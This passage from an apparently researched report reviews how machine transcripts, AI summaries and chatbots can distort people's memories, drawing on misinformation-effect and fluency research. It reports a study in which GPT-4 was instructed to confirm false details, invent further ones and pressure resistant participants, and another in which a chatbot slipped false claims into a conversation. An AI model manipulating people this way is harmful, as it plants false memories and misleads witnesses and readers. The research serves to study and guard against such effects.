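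A rough calculation supports this. Simonotti and colleagues cite human error rates of 3 to 10%, depending on the speech and the time available. The software that Harrington and colleagues tested got about 10% of words wrong. If checkers corrected 30 to 50% of those errors, 5 to 7% of words would still be wrong, which is within the human range. These figures come from different recordings, and none of the experiments measured the effect of fatigue, so the calculation shows only that the claim is reasonable. Transcripts with the same error rate could also carry different risks, because a person working from scratch tends to omit what is unclear, whereas a checked draft may keep a mistake that nothing marks as uncertain.

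A machine transcript that has been checked against the audio is probably better than a paraphrase for a clear recording of a routine interview, if people keep the recording and can return to it. The case for using one is much weaker when the audio is indistinct. Harrington sees no role for automatic speech recognition with such audio at present, because the drafts are worst when listeners are most open to suggestion.

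A cheaper precaution than the full expert procedure would be to have someone who has not seen the draft transcribe the important passages from the audio. A lawyer who chose those passages by reading the draft might well pass over "Yeah I know", so the second transcriber should also transcribe some passages chosen at random. Comparing these random passages with the checked draft would give an estimate of how many errors the checker had missed in the rest.

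## Can a later account change what witnesses remember being said?

When nobody has kept the recording, the only check on a machine transcript or summary is the memory of the people who took part, and they have often read the text before anyone asks them what was said. Psychologists have studied how misleading accounts affect witnesses since the 1970s, mostly using accounts of traffic accidents rather than conversations. They agree that misleading accounts make witnesses' reports less accurate, but they disagree about why.

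### A verb and a road sign

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going, varying only the verb in the question. The students' estimates averaged 40.8 mph for "smashed into", 34.0 mph for "hit" and 31.8 mph for "contacted". The true speed had little effect on the estimates, which averaged 37.7 mph for a staged crash at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one of the crashes at 40 mph.

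Loftus and Palmer pointed out that a student who can't decide between 30 and 40 mph may take a hint from the verb without remembering the crash any differently. In their second experiment, they therefore asked about something the speed question had not mentioned. Of 150 students who watched a film of a crash, 50 answered the "smashed" question, 50 the "hit" question and 50 no question about speed. A week later, all of them said whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of the others. Higher speed estimates explained only part of this difference. Among students who had estimated 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group.

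Loftus and Palmer proposed that the film and the question had merged into one memory. Some of the 16 may instead have reasoned that a smash usually breaks glass. Either way, the question had not said there was broken glass. Similarly, a summary saying that a speaker "admitted" something they had only mentioned might leave a participant remembering a guilty tone of voice.

*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) tested whether mentioning a false detail after an event changes what people remember seeing. In one experiment, 195 students watched 30 slides in which a red Datsun knocks down a pedestrian. About half saw the car waiting at a stop sign, and the rest saw it at a yield sign. A questionnaire then mentioned one of the signs in passing, correctly for some students and wrongly for others. After 20 minutes of unrelated reading, the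 students had to choose which of two slides they had seen, one with each sign. They chose correctly 75% of the time if the questionnaire had mentioned the correct sign and 41% of the time if it had mentioned the wrong one.

That gap overstates the harm, because the more accurate group had received a reminder. Another of their experiments had a better baseline and was closer to reading a summary. Eighty people saw slides of a different accident, then read a three-paragraph description supposedly written by someone who had looked at them for much longer. The description got some details wrong, such as putting a shovel against a tree where the slide had skis. People chose the correct slide 70.8% of the time when the description had left the detail out, and 55.3% when it had got it wrong.

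When students read the false detail also affected their accuracy. In an experiment with 648 students, some took the test 20 minutes after the slides and others up to a week later. Students who read the false detail straight after the slides got 46% right, but those who read it just before the test got 31.5%. The second group's memory of the slides was older when they read the false detail, and their memory of the false detail was fresher when they took the test. The experiment could not separate these two effects. Within two days, students who had read nothing about the sign did no better than chance.

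### Can scores fall if nobody has lost a memory?

In 1985 McCloskey and Zaragoza argued that this type of test cannot show whether anyone's memory has changed. Suppose 100 people see a thief take a hammer, and 40 of them remember it. The other 60 have to guess between a hammer and a screwdriver, and 30 guess right, so the group scores 70%. Another 100 people see the same theft, and 40 of them also remember the hammer, but this group then reads that the thief took a screwdriver. The 40 who remember the hammer still choose it. Of the other 60, 30 choose the screwdriver because they read about it, and 15 of the remaining 30 guess right. The score falls to 55%, even though the account has not made anyone forget anything.

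These invented scores are almost identical to the real ones for the skis and the shovel.

McCloskey and Zaragoza solved this by leaving the screwdriver out of the test and asking people to choose between the hammer and something new, such as a wrench. The 30 people who had adopted the screwdriver now have to guess as well, and the 15 who guess right bring the score back to 70%. If the account has damaged memories, the score stays below 70%. The last row of this table shows the case where ten of the 40 people who remembered the hammer lost that memory and adopted the screwdriver.

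| What 100 people read | Standard test: hammer or screwdriver | Modified test: hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the tool | 70% | 70% |
| "Screwdriver", no memories lost | 55% | 70% |
| "Screwdriver", ten memories lost | 45% | 65% |

In McCloskey and Zaragoza's six experiments, misled people did much worse than the control group on the standard test but about as well on the modified one. They concluded that a misleading account does not impair memory of the event. Replying in *Fate of Memory* (1985), Loftus and co-authors accepted that McCloskey and Zaragoza may be right that a wrong choice on the standard test is hard to interpret as evidence of impaired memory. Loftus and co-authors added that they had recognized the other explanations in 1978. In that earlier work, 90 people filled in a diagram of the accident right after seeing the slides, and 45% put in the correct sign.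 Many people had evidently noticed the sign, but many others may not have, and the questionnaire could have filled that gap.

The modified test has limits too, because it can miss two kinds of misled witness. A person who remembers the hammer but trusts the account will choose the hammer once the screwdriver is no longer an option. A person with a vivid false memory of a screwdriver has to guess, just like somebody who remembers nothing. Both could still mislead a court, because a lawyer who asks "What did the thief take?" leaves them free to answer "a screwdriver."

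Later research suggests that some impairment occurs. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) cites a 1994 meta-analysis that statistically pooled earlier experiments and found a small but reliable effect even on the modified test. When other researchers timed people's answers on that test, misled people were as accurate as controls but slower, even when they were right, so the false detail seems to have interfered in a way that accuracy scores don't measure.

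*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pools 480 studies with about 59,000 participants. On average, a misleading account lowered accuracy substantially, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation (g = 0.735, 95% CI 0.663 to 0.808). The results varied so much that the review suggests treating the misinformation effect as a group of related phenomena. The effect was also larger in studies where the control group was more accurate. If the account only filled gaps in memory, the effect should be smaller in those studies, because people who remember more have fewer gaps. Damage and deference fit this result better because both require an original memory, though the studies may have differed in other ways.

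### Deference or a mistaken source?

Loftus, Miller and Burns tried to find out how many students had knowingly gone along with the questionnaire. They told 90 students afterward that it might have mentioned a sign, and asked which sign they had seen and which they had read about. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen the wrong sign, two (12%) answered both questions correctly. Few students therefore seem to have knowingly deferred to the questionnaire, though this count would leave out any who deferred and then forgot what it had mentioned.

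Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) tested this another way in *The misinformation effect*. They repeated one of the 1978 experiments online, using a crash filmed in the video game Grand Theft Auto and written statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again chose the correct sign less often than controls. The researchers then gave participants four options instead of two and had them bet points on their answers. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so a wish to give the expected answer probably explains only part of it. Betting does not rule out deference, though, because someone who trusts another witness more than their own memory would sensibly bet on that witness's account.

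In 1989, Lindsay and Johnson offered a third explanation, poor source monitoring. People may remember both the hammer and the screwdriver but not which one they saw. A yes-or-no question such as "Was there a screwdriver?" then encourages them to say yes, because the screwdriver is familiar. When Lindsay and Johnson instead asked people to choose the source of each item, the misinformation effect disappeared. *And that's the way it was*, a later thesis on eyewitness accuracy, objects that Lindsay and Johnson's participants read the misleading text immediately after the event, whereas real witnesses may testify years later.

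Asking people where they learned a detail does not always help. Blank and Launay cite several experiments in which people often claimed to have seen a detail they had only read about. Lindsay also used a stricter procedure, telling participants before the test that the account contained no correct answers to the questions. Anyone who remembers reading about the screwdriver should then reject it, and has no reason to trust the account or to repeat it to please the experimenter. A person who still reports the screwdriver probably remembers reading about it as seeing it.

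Experiments that present the misleading account before the event could help to separate these explanations, since an account cannot overwrite a memory that does not yet exist. Wiechert and colleagues found no effect in this order. They see this as evidence that a false detail normally blocks or replaces the original one, rather than just coming to mind more easily, but they caution that the order itself may have caused the result. Lindsay and Johnson, however, had found an effect in this order, which confusion about where a detail came from would explain but overwriting would not. Each process probably accounts for some wrong answers, and the mix depends on how well people remember the event and how they are tested on it.

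### Why exact words are easy to replace

People forget wording much faster than meaning. In 1967 Jacqueline Sachs played recorded passages to listeners and tested their memory of one sentence from each. Listeners who had just heard the sentence noticed almost any change to it. After another 80 syllables, less than half a minute of speech, they still noticed most changes of meaning, such as a change in who had sent a letter to whom, but they could barely tell when only the wording had changed.

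After some months, people may misremember even the meaning of what was said. In 1973 John Dean, a former White House lawyer, gave the Senate a detailed account of conversations with President Nixon about the Watergate cover-up. It later emerged that Nixon had recorded them. In 1981 Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with transcripts of the recordings and found that Dean's account of one important meeting was wrong about both the wording and much of the substance. Dean was still right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it. Nobody had given Dean a false transcript. He seems to have reconstructed individual conversations from what he knew of the whole affair.

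In *How We Remember Conversation*, Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) describe two demands on memory that partly conflict. During a conversation, people use memory to follow where it is going, keep track of unresolved points and judge what the other person knows and intends. To remember the conversation later, they need the gist of what each person said and the context. Neither requires the exact words, unless somebody later asks for them.

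In *Memcons*, Brown-Schmidt, Benjamin and two colleagues had pairs of people hold a conversation, and one person in each pair wrote a record of it shortly afterward. A week later, the people who had written a record recalled more details than their partners did, and both were largely accurate. But only 4.7% of the details appeared in both partners' recall. If a transcript gets a detail wrong, there may well be only one person who can contradict it, or nobody. People can recognize more than they can recall unprompted, however, so a participant might still notice a mistake when reading the transcript.

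McCloskey and Zaragoza's arithmetic shows that when few people remember a speaker's exact words, a wrong transcript can mislead most people without destroying any memories. Suppose only 10% remember the wording and the rest guess between two versions. Without a transcript, 55% choose correctly. If half of those who have forgotten adopt the wrong transcript's version and the others still guess, the figure falls to 32.5%, and most people now choose words that the speaker never used.

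Participants are probably most likely to miss an error that keeps the gist. If somebody said "I'll see what I can do about the bill" and the transcript has "I'll take care of the bill," a participant who remembers only that the speaker was going to deal with the bill has no reason to object, even though the second version is much closer to a promise. A transcript that turns "I didn't say I'd pay" into "I did say I'd pay" contradicts the gist, so a participant is more likely to notice. In their history of the research, Loftus and colleagues suggest that people become less able to detect these discrepancies as their memory of the event fades.

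The idea that a later account can change what witnesses remember being said is still an inference from separate lines of research. Few experiments seem to have given people a false transcript of a conversation they took part in. Most of the research, including some recent experiments in which AI supplied the misleading details, tests memory for things people saw. Loftus and colleagues describe a study of military personnel who had been through a stressful 30-minute interrogation. Even there, the false memories they describe were about the interrogator's identity and whether the room contained a weapon or a telephone.

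Memory of a conversation could be easier to distort than memory of a road sign, because a remark and its transcript are both words and may be harder to tell apart later than a slide and a questionnaire. But a person arguing about their own money probably pays more attention than a student watching slides.

According to the NSW Bar Association's *Conversational evidence*, an Australian judge drew on the psychology of memory to hold that evidence of a conversation should match the kind of memory the witness has. A witness who remembers only the gist should give it in indirect speech, and the judge saw no general reason to think testimony in direct speech more reliable. This approach would also help with machine transcripts, because a witness who has read one and then quotes a long exchange word for word may be remembering the transcript rather than the conversation.

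### Does a warning help after someone has read the account?

Blank and Launay analysed 25 papers in which researchers warned people about a misleading account after they had read it and just before the memory test. Eight of the papers allowed a full comparison with people who were not warned. The table shows how often people correctly remembered the original details.

| | No warning | Warning just before the test |
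|---|---|---|
| Misled about the detail | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| Not misled about the detail | 74.7% | 71.4% |

The warning reduced the gap from about 23 percentage points to eight. It also reduced the share of misled people who reported the false detail from 42.3% to 28.5%, still above the 19.5% among warned people who had not been misled. A warning can also make people distrust accurate information, but the small drop among people who had not been misled was not statistically significant.

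These warnings came too late to affect how people had stored the account, so much of the memory that the account seemed to have erased must still have been available. On a test with only two options, a warning could raise scores even if people remembered nothing, because they could reject the option they had read about. But only a few of the results came from such tests, and about 40% came from tests in which people had to recall the detail themselves.

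Warning people that the account *might* contain errors was not significantly less effective than telling them that it did, though Blank and Launay caution that they had too few studies to detect modest differences. This is encouraging, since nobody who labels a machine transcript knows in advance which lines are wrong. In three papers, the researchers told participants why they had planted false details and how the experiment worked, and no significant misinformation effect remained. The advantage of these explanations over other warnings became borderline in a stricter analysis.

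More specific warnings may work better. In a 1993 experiment by Wright, participants learned that one detail was false (the woman in the slides had *not* had cereal with her breakfast), and the effect almost disappeared. Loftus and colleagues cite research from 2017 in which warnings about particular items worked much better than general ones. But someone who knows which line of a transcript is wrong can correct it instead of warning readers about it.

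The evidence on when to warn people is mixed. Loftus and colleagues describe early experiments in which a warning helped much more if it came before the misleading account than after it. In a 2020 experiment, people saw an event and then heard misleading audio about it, and a warning improved accuracy by a similar amount whether it came before or after the audio. The warnings also increased activity in visual regions of the brain and reduced it in auditory ones, which is consistent with people relying more on what they had seen. Other research suggests that warnings given in advance lose their effect after a long delay. A notice at the top of a transcript may therefore do little for a participant who has to recall the meeting six months later, unless somebody repeats it then.

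Repeating a false detail makes it harder to correct. In an experiment with a film of a burglary, people who encountered a false suggestion three times were more likely to accept it than those who encountered it once, especially if it came in different forms, such as speech and writing. A 2003 study found that a warning straight after the misleading account worked if the false detail had appeared once, but not if it had appeared repeatedly. Research from 2022, however, found that both general and specific warnings could help even with repeated details. A mistake in a machine transcript can easily spread to the summary, a task list and a follow-up email, and then be repeated aloud at the next meeting.

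A useful warning might therefore come just before a participant gives an account, and explain why software makes mistakes that read smoothly. This resembles the explanations that worked best in the experiments, though nobody seems to have tested it with transcripts. Participants can also write down what they remember before they read the machine's version. In Vanderbilt University's *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (2023), Brown-Schmidt explains that trying to recall a conversation makes it easier to recall again later. The people who did this in the experiment were no more accurate than their partners, but they remembered more, and they had a record that no transcript had influenced.

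## What happens to memory when the later account is written by AI?

Reading an AI-written report that contains errors can make people's memory of an incident less accurate. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate written summary of a domestic-violence incident. Twenty-four hours later, they read either an accurate AI-generated police report of it or one that contained misinformation. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

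The misinformation significantly impaired people's memory of the incident and influenced how they perceived it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. For example, someone who misremembers which partner was injured may also blame the wrong person.

Actively searching the report for errors and watching body-worn camera footage of the incident both reduced these effects. Spearing and colleagues call these safeguards "largely effective" in the article, but credit them with only "partial protection" in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). The two descriptions can both be true if the safeguards removed most of the effects but not all.

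### A memory of a text

The participants had only read about the incident before they saw the AI report, so they may have found the two texts easy to confuse. An officer who was at the scene also remembers the room and the voices, which could make a false sentence in the report easier to reject. But an officer dealing with a violent quarrel may miss details that a person reading at a desk would notice. The participants were more like a prosecutor who reads one account of an incident one day and another the next.

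As in the 1978 road-sign experiment, the two groups may differ partly because the accurate account refreshed people's memories.

People who identify with the police may trust a police report more than their own memory. They may also remember an incident in a way that favors officers. A warning just before the test would help to distinguish between these explanations. Officers who review AI drafts probably identify with the police more than most people do, though they have training and experience that the participants may have lacked.

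### Why the safeguards might work

A reader who searches for errors has to compare each statement with what they remember. The instruction to search also implies that the report may be wrong, so it works partly as a warning before the reader has accepted anything. But people can catch an error this way only if they still remember the original detail, which is much easier one day after reading a short summary than six months after a night shift. A participant in an experiment will probably also search harder than an officer with a pile of reports to approve.

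Footage helps even people who have forgotten the detail, because it is evidence that doesn't depend on their memory. These participants were also seeing the incident for the first time, so the footage did more than refresh their memory. But footage can correct only errors about what the camera recorded, and if the sound is poor, the report may prime viewers to hear its version of a disputed remark. Watching the footage before reading the report would avoid this problem, but it would take up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

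### A chatbot that answers back

An interviewer can introduce a false detail in a question and then respond to the answer. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a store. After a short game of Pac-Man, 150 of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. The other 50 skipped this step. One misleading question asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

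Fifty people answered these questions in an online survey. Another 50 answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and the last 50 answered a chatbot that used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to comment on each answer. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to mislead people. When a participant accepted a false detail, the chatbot confirmed it and often added more invented details. It told participants who rejected one that their answer did not fit the evidence or what most people had said. None of the robbers had a tattoo, but one participant was not sure whether any did. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it.

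A few minutes later, everyone answered 25 follow-up questions on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five of the questions were about false details, and any answer above 4 to one of those counted as a false memory. All but six people answered the questions again a week later. The table gives the share of answers to those five questions that counted as false memories.

| Questioning | Same session | One week later |
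|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

In the first session, the chatbot that commented on answers produced significantly more false memories than the survey or the scripted chatbot. The scripted chatbot and the survey did not differ significantly, even though one group believed a police AI was questioning them. The feedback therefore seems to have mattered more than the belief that a machine was asking the questions.

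Chan and colleagues stress that the false memories induced by the commenting chatbot were as numerous a week later. But the rate in the group with no questioning nearly doubled over the same week, so the gap between the two groups shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. That group had encountered all the false details in the first follow-up test, where being asked whether one of the robbers had a tattoo, for example, can suggest that he did. Some of the false memories recorded a week later may therefore have come from the first test.

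The finding on confidence also needs care because the measure mixes how sure people were with how many of them had a false memory at all. On a scale from 0 to 3, average confidence in false memories was 1.02 after the commenting chatbot and 0.475 with no questioning. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so an average of 0.475 is possible only if people without false memories counted as zero.

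A written report doesn't put this pressure on its readers. In the interview, participants had to answer each question, and a yes committed them to the false detail before the chatbot praised the answer and repeated the detail in new words. The chatbot tried again with those who resisted. A report contains the same errors for every reader, and a reader who doubts one faces no further persuasion. But the errors are surrounded by a complete and mostly correct story, which could make them harder to notice. The 36.4% is therefore a poor guide to how often people would adopt errors from a report, or from ordinary chatbots, which aren't usually instructed to plant five false details.

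### Summaries and conversations with the same kind of errors

Members of the same group later directly compared written summaries with conversations. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article and then read an honest or misleading summary of it, discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, or did neither.

Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the study had 36 people in each condition. Each person read one of three articles, on elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. The summaries and conversations came from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. Participants then answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each of 15 points had appeared in the original article. Ten were key points from the article and five were misinformation.

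People who talked to the misleading chatbot reported more false memories than any other group and remembered the fewest true points. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an unsigned blog post about the research, puts their false memories at 2.92 times the level in the group with no summary or conversation. The misleading summaries produced slightly more false memories than the honest conditions, but Hedrih reports that the difference could have been due to chance.

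The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of summaries, so it does not show that misleading summaries are harmless. A simple comparison of two groups of 36 would detect a misinformation effect of the average size in earlier research nearly nine times in ten, but an effect half that size only about one time in three.

*Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* gives an example of how the chatbot introduced false points. During a conversation about shop theft, it mentioned rumors that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then asked what the participant thought about balancing security and privacy. To answer, the participant had to think about the false claim, though not necessarily judge it. The chatbot did not say the rumor came from the article, so anyone who later attributed it to the article had either confused the two sources or assumed that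 the chatbot was passing on what the article said.

A conversation may also take longer than reading a summary, so some of the difference could come from spending more time with the false material. Unlike in the robbery experiment, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less confident in what they recalled than the other groups that had used AI. Perhaps they had noticed that the conversation did not quite match the article, whereas the police chatbot in the robbery experiment told people that their false answers were correct.

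### A false summary a day after an accident

A third experiment did find a large effect of written summaries. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people an animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later gave them an accurate or misleading summary of it. The car approached either a stop sign or a yield sign, as in the 1978 experiment. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that the researchers recruited 331 people and waited 24 to 48 hours before showing them the summary. People who read an accurate summary remembered the key details correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read a misleading one.

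The gap was nearly as large in 1978, and in both experiments the accurate account widened it by serving as a reminder.

The results of the experiments with AI-written accounts are easier to compare side by side.

| Original | Delay before the later account | Later account | Effect of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written summary of a domestic-violence incident | 24 hours | Police report | Memory significantly less accurate than after an accurate report |
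| Silent robbery video | A few minutes | Chatbot interview with feedback | 36.4% false memories, against 10.8% with no questioning |
| Article | A few minutes | Summary | Slight rise, possibly chance |
| Article | A few minutes | Conversation with a chatbot | More false memories than in any other group |
| Animated accident | 24 to 48 hours | Summary | 44.8% correct, against 83.6% after an accurate summary |

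The two written accounts that clearly affected memory came at least a day after the original, while the one with no clear effect came within minutes. This fits the older idea that people notice discrepancies less as their memory of the event fades. If that idea is right, a misleading summary of a meeting is more dangerous the next day than right after the meeting ends. Interactive accounts may mislead people even without a delay, since both chatbots did so within minutes.

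However, the experiments differed in other ways. Two compared false accounts with accurate ones, which widens the gap, while the robbery experiment compared false accounts with no account. The article experiment let people answer "unsure", which gave those with a weak memory an alternative to guessing. Giving the same misleading summary to some people after five minutes and to others after a day would test the effect of the delay much better.

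### Would a human-written account do the same?

None of these experiments compared an AI-written account with a human-written one containing the same errors. So they show that false accounts from AI can mislead people, but not that they mislead people more than human-written ones do.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno came closest to comparing AI-written summaries with human-written ones. They told some participants that an AI had prepared the summary and others that a person had, and this made no difference to how often people accepted the false details. This tests only the effect of who participants believed had written the summary. A person actually writing one might choose different words, leave different things out or express doubt where a model does not.

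Other evidence suggests that errors made by humans affect memory in much the same way. CREST's *In the misinformation age, remember that your memories might be fake news* describes an experiment in which people watched body-worn camera footage of an officer striking an unarmed civilian with a baton, then read the officer's report, which contained many factual errors. Their answers often matched the report. Chan and colleagues cite research in which a social robot that gave people incorrect information before a memory test influenced them about as much as a human did. They also cite earlier work in which confirming a witness's invented answers increased false memories. A human interviewer using the police chatbot's script might therefore have done just as much harm.

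So the most likely explanation for the results is the ordinary misinformation effect, and the AI may have added little to it. AI could still change how often people encounter false accounts and what kinds of errors those accounts contain. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), Sim, Eiger and Kohno also asked two consumer AI systems for neutral, factual summaries of two near-identical 25-second clips. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit somebody, an omission that a human witness seems unlikely to make.

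The systems, ChatGPT and Gemini, also left out about half of the central events on average. They were working from video, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a model summarizes a transcript. But omissions differ from the errors in the memory experiment, where the false summaries contained altered details. If real summaries more often leave things out, researchers also need to know how omissions affect memory. A reader who saw the collision might notice at once that it was missing, but could forget a less dramatic event because the summary didn't mention it.

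### Summaries before, during and after the source

People sometimes read a summary before or alongside the original. They may read one before playing the recording of a call they missed, or keep one open beside a long document. Profeti and Pinzauti (2026), in *The Product Manager and the AI Buffer*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, tested how the timing of a summary affects memory for short articles. The participants who received AI summaries saw them before, during or after reading, as a paragraph or as separate bullet points.

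The summaries helped people recognize correct answers in a multiple-choice test, but did not help them recall the articles freely. The benefit was largest when people saw the summary before the article, and the timing mainly affected how much they learned about the points the summary covered. A summary seen first may show readers what to remember, which is useful if it covers the right points.

Bullet-point summaries made people more likely than paragraph summaries did to choose false answers designed to tempt them, with an odds ratio of 5.93. At that ratio, if one in five paragraph readers chose such an answer, about three in five bullet-point readers would. Profeti and Pinzauti suggest that fragments make it harder to keep track of where information came from. But the experiment had only 36 participants, including a group without summaries, so the true ratio could be very different. The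 test is worth repeating with more people because many meeting tools produce bullet points.

The effect of reading an inaccurate summary first is less clear. Earlier experiments disagree on whether a misleading account presented before an event has any effect. A summary that mentions a disputed phrase could also prime people to hear it in poor audio. It may therefore be best to read the summary first when learning from a clear recording, but to listen first when checking the summary against a poor recording.

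People may also misjudge how much a summary has influenced them. *First Impressions* (2026) examined AI summaries shown alongside user reviews. Participants mostly ranked the summaries as less influential than the reviews, and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way. The study tested judgments rather than memory, but it is a reason not to rely on a witness's assurance that they ignored a summary they had read.

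### When people write the account with AI

A witness can also use a language model to write down their own memories. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of an intrusion and robbery. After 15 minutes, the participants wrote a statement with help from GPT. The experiment was partly about how they used it, so some had the ordinary version and others had one that followed a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses.

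Users of the ordinary version developed their own methods. Some asked it to build on what they remembered, some treated it as a coach, and some asked for details they might have missed. Asking for missed details is risky because a model with no access to the event can supply only what usually happens in a robbery. In this group, people who believed they had understood the event more clearly were more likely to trust GPT's output. In the protocol group, people's sense of how clearly they remembered matched their actual recall more closely.

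In a questionnaire an hour later, users of the ordinary version also disapproved of the intruder significantly more than users of the other version did. As in the domestic-violence experiment, the software seems to have affected people's judgment of an incident as well as their account of it. But nobody wrote a statement without AI, so we can't tell whether either version improved or harmed memory.

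Editing an AI draft may make it harder to remember where its content came from. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested how well people remember what they created with AI. Participants correctly identified the source of an idea 92.4% of the time when they had worked without AI, and 79.3% of the time when AI had helped with both the idea and its elaboration. When the idea had come from AI and they had elaborated it themselves, accuracy fell to 37.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two sources.

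An officer who rewrites a sentence from an AI draft could later face a similar difficulty, although inventing an idea is different from witnessing an event. The officer might remember writing the sentence but not that the claim came from the software. Keeping the first draft would at least let someone check.

### From videos and articles to conversations

None of the experiments with AI-written accounts tested people's memory of a meeting or phone call in which they had spoken. The robbery video had no sound, and the other originals were texts and short clips. People forget exact wording quickly, so a false quotation might be easier to plant than a false road sign. But people who took part in a meeting know what they wanted and what they would never have agreed to, which might help them reject a false summary.

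An experiment could settle some of this. Researchers would record real discussions and, a day later, give some participants an accurate summary, some a summary with a few altered remarks, and some no summary. Human and AI writers would each produce versions with the same alterations. Participants would first say what they remembered, then where they had learned each detail, and finally what they remembered after being told which lines were false. Researchers would check these answers against the recording. If the AI version misled more people than the human one, the difference would come from how it was written, but if both misled people equally, the errors themselves would be the problem.

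## Does fluent wording itself make readers believe an account?

Smooth wording probably makes an account somewhat easier to believe, but false content can mislead people without it. In the 1970s, questionnaires and descriptions written by human researchers misled witnesses, sometimes with a single wrong word. In the experiment with police reports, AI wrote both the accurate and the misleading versions, so fluent prose can't easily explain why the misleading one did more harm.

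Fluent wording could still add to the effect. Suppose two transcripts contain the same false admission, surrounded by clean sentences in one and garbled sentences in the other. A reader may well trust the clean transcript more, because it is easier to read, because nothing in it suggests doubt, or because the reader has faith in the software.

### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person reads and understands a text. People can mistake this ease for a sign of truth, much as listeners in the experiments on hearing judged background noise to be quieter when the words were familiar.

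In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, in colors that made them easy or hard to read. The colors had nothing to do with whether the statements were true. People called the hard-to-read statements true about as often as they would by guessing, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

Repeating a statement also makes people more likely to believe it. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate plausible but obscure statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The students grew more confident in the repeated statements, whether true or false, while their belief in the others did not change. Psychologists call this the truth effect, and the usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process. In 2010 Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies of it and found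 a moderate effect, roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations depending on the measure.

Most people had no other way to judge these statements, so even a weak cue could influence their guess. Someone reading a transcript can use the rest of the conversation, and a participant can also use their memory of it. Pale type is also different from clumsy grammar. A well-formed sentence may be more believable because it makes more sense, not just because it is easier to read.

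People can also learn to distrust statements that are easy to read. In 2007 Christian Unkelbach trained people on statements in which the easy-to-read ones were mostly false, and these people then became less likely to judge easy-to-read statements true. This suggests that people treat ease of reading as a sign of truth because, in their experience, easy-to-read statements are usually true.

That experience may be a poor guide to machine transcripts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one line in ten is wrong and that 95% of the correct lines read smoothly. If a careless typist made the transcript, perhaps only 40% of the wrong lines read smoothly, so a smooth line has a 4.5% chance of being wrong. If software made it and 80% of the wrong lines read smoothly, the chance is 8.6%. A reader used to the typist would underestimate the risk by about half.

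Some evidence suggests that people find false information harder to recognize when AI wrote it. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, cite an experiment in which people judged true tweets faster and more accurately when AI had written them, but were worse at spotting false information in AI-written tweets than in human-written ones. They suggest that AI text may be easier to read and that readers take this ease as a sign of accuracy. But AI and human writers may also have chosen different claims and arguments, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ease of reading.

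Text that is easier to read may also be easier to remember. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 193 people in the United States read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either in a ChatGPT summary or in a blog post by experts, and then tested them on the facts. In a second experiment, about 1,900 people read ChatGPT summaries or shortened Wikipedia articles about the strike and about student protests that began in 1968. In both experiments, people who read ChatGPT's version scored 0.48 standard deviations higher. With a difference that large, the average reader of the AI text would outscore about 68% of those who read the human one.

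ChatGPT's sentences tended to be shorter than Wikipedia's, and its text scored as more readable on two standard formulas. Karell and colleagues had too few texts to show that these features caused the difference. In the first experiment, they also told ChatGPT which questions its summary needed to answer, an advantage the blog's writers didn't have.

The tests measured recall of accurate facts immediately after reading. If the advantage also applied to false details, a readable summary would make its mistakes more memorable, but readers can remember that a summary contains a claim without believing it.

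### Length and confidence

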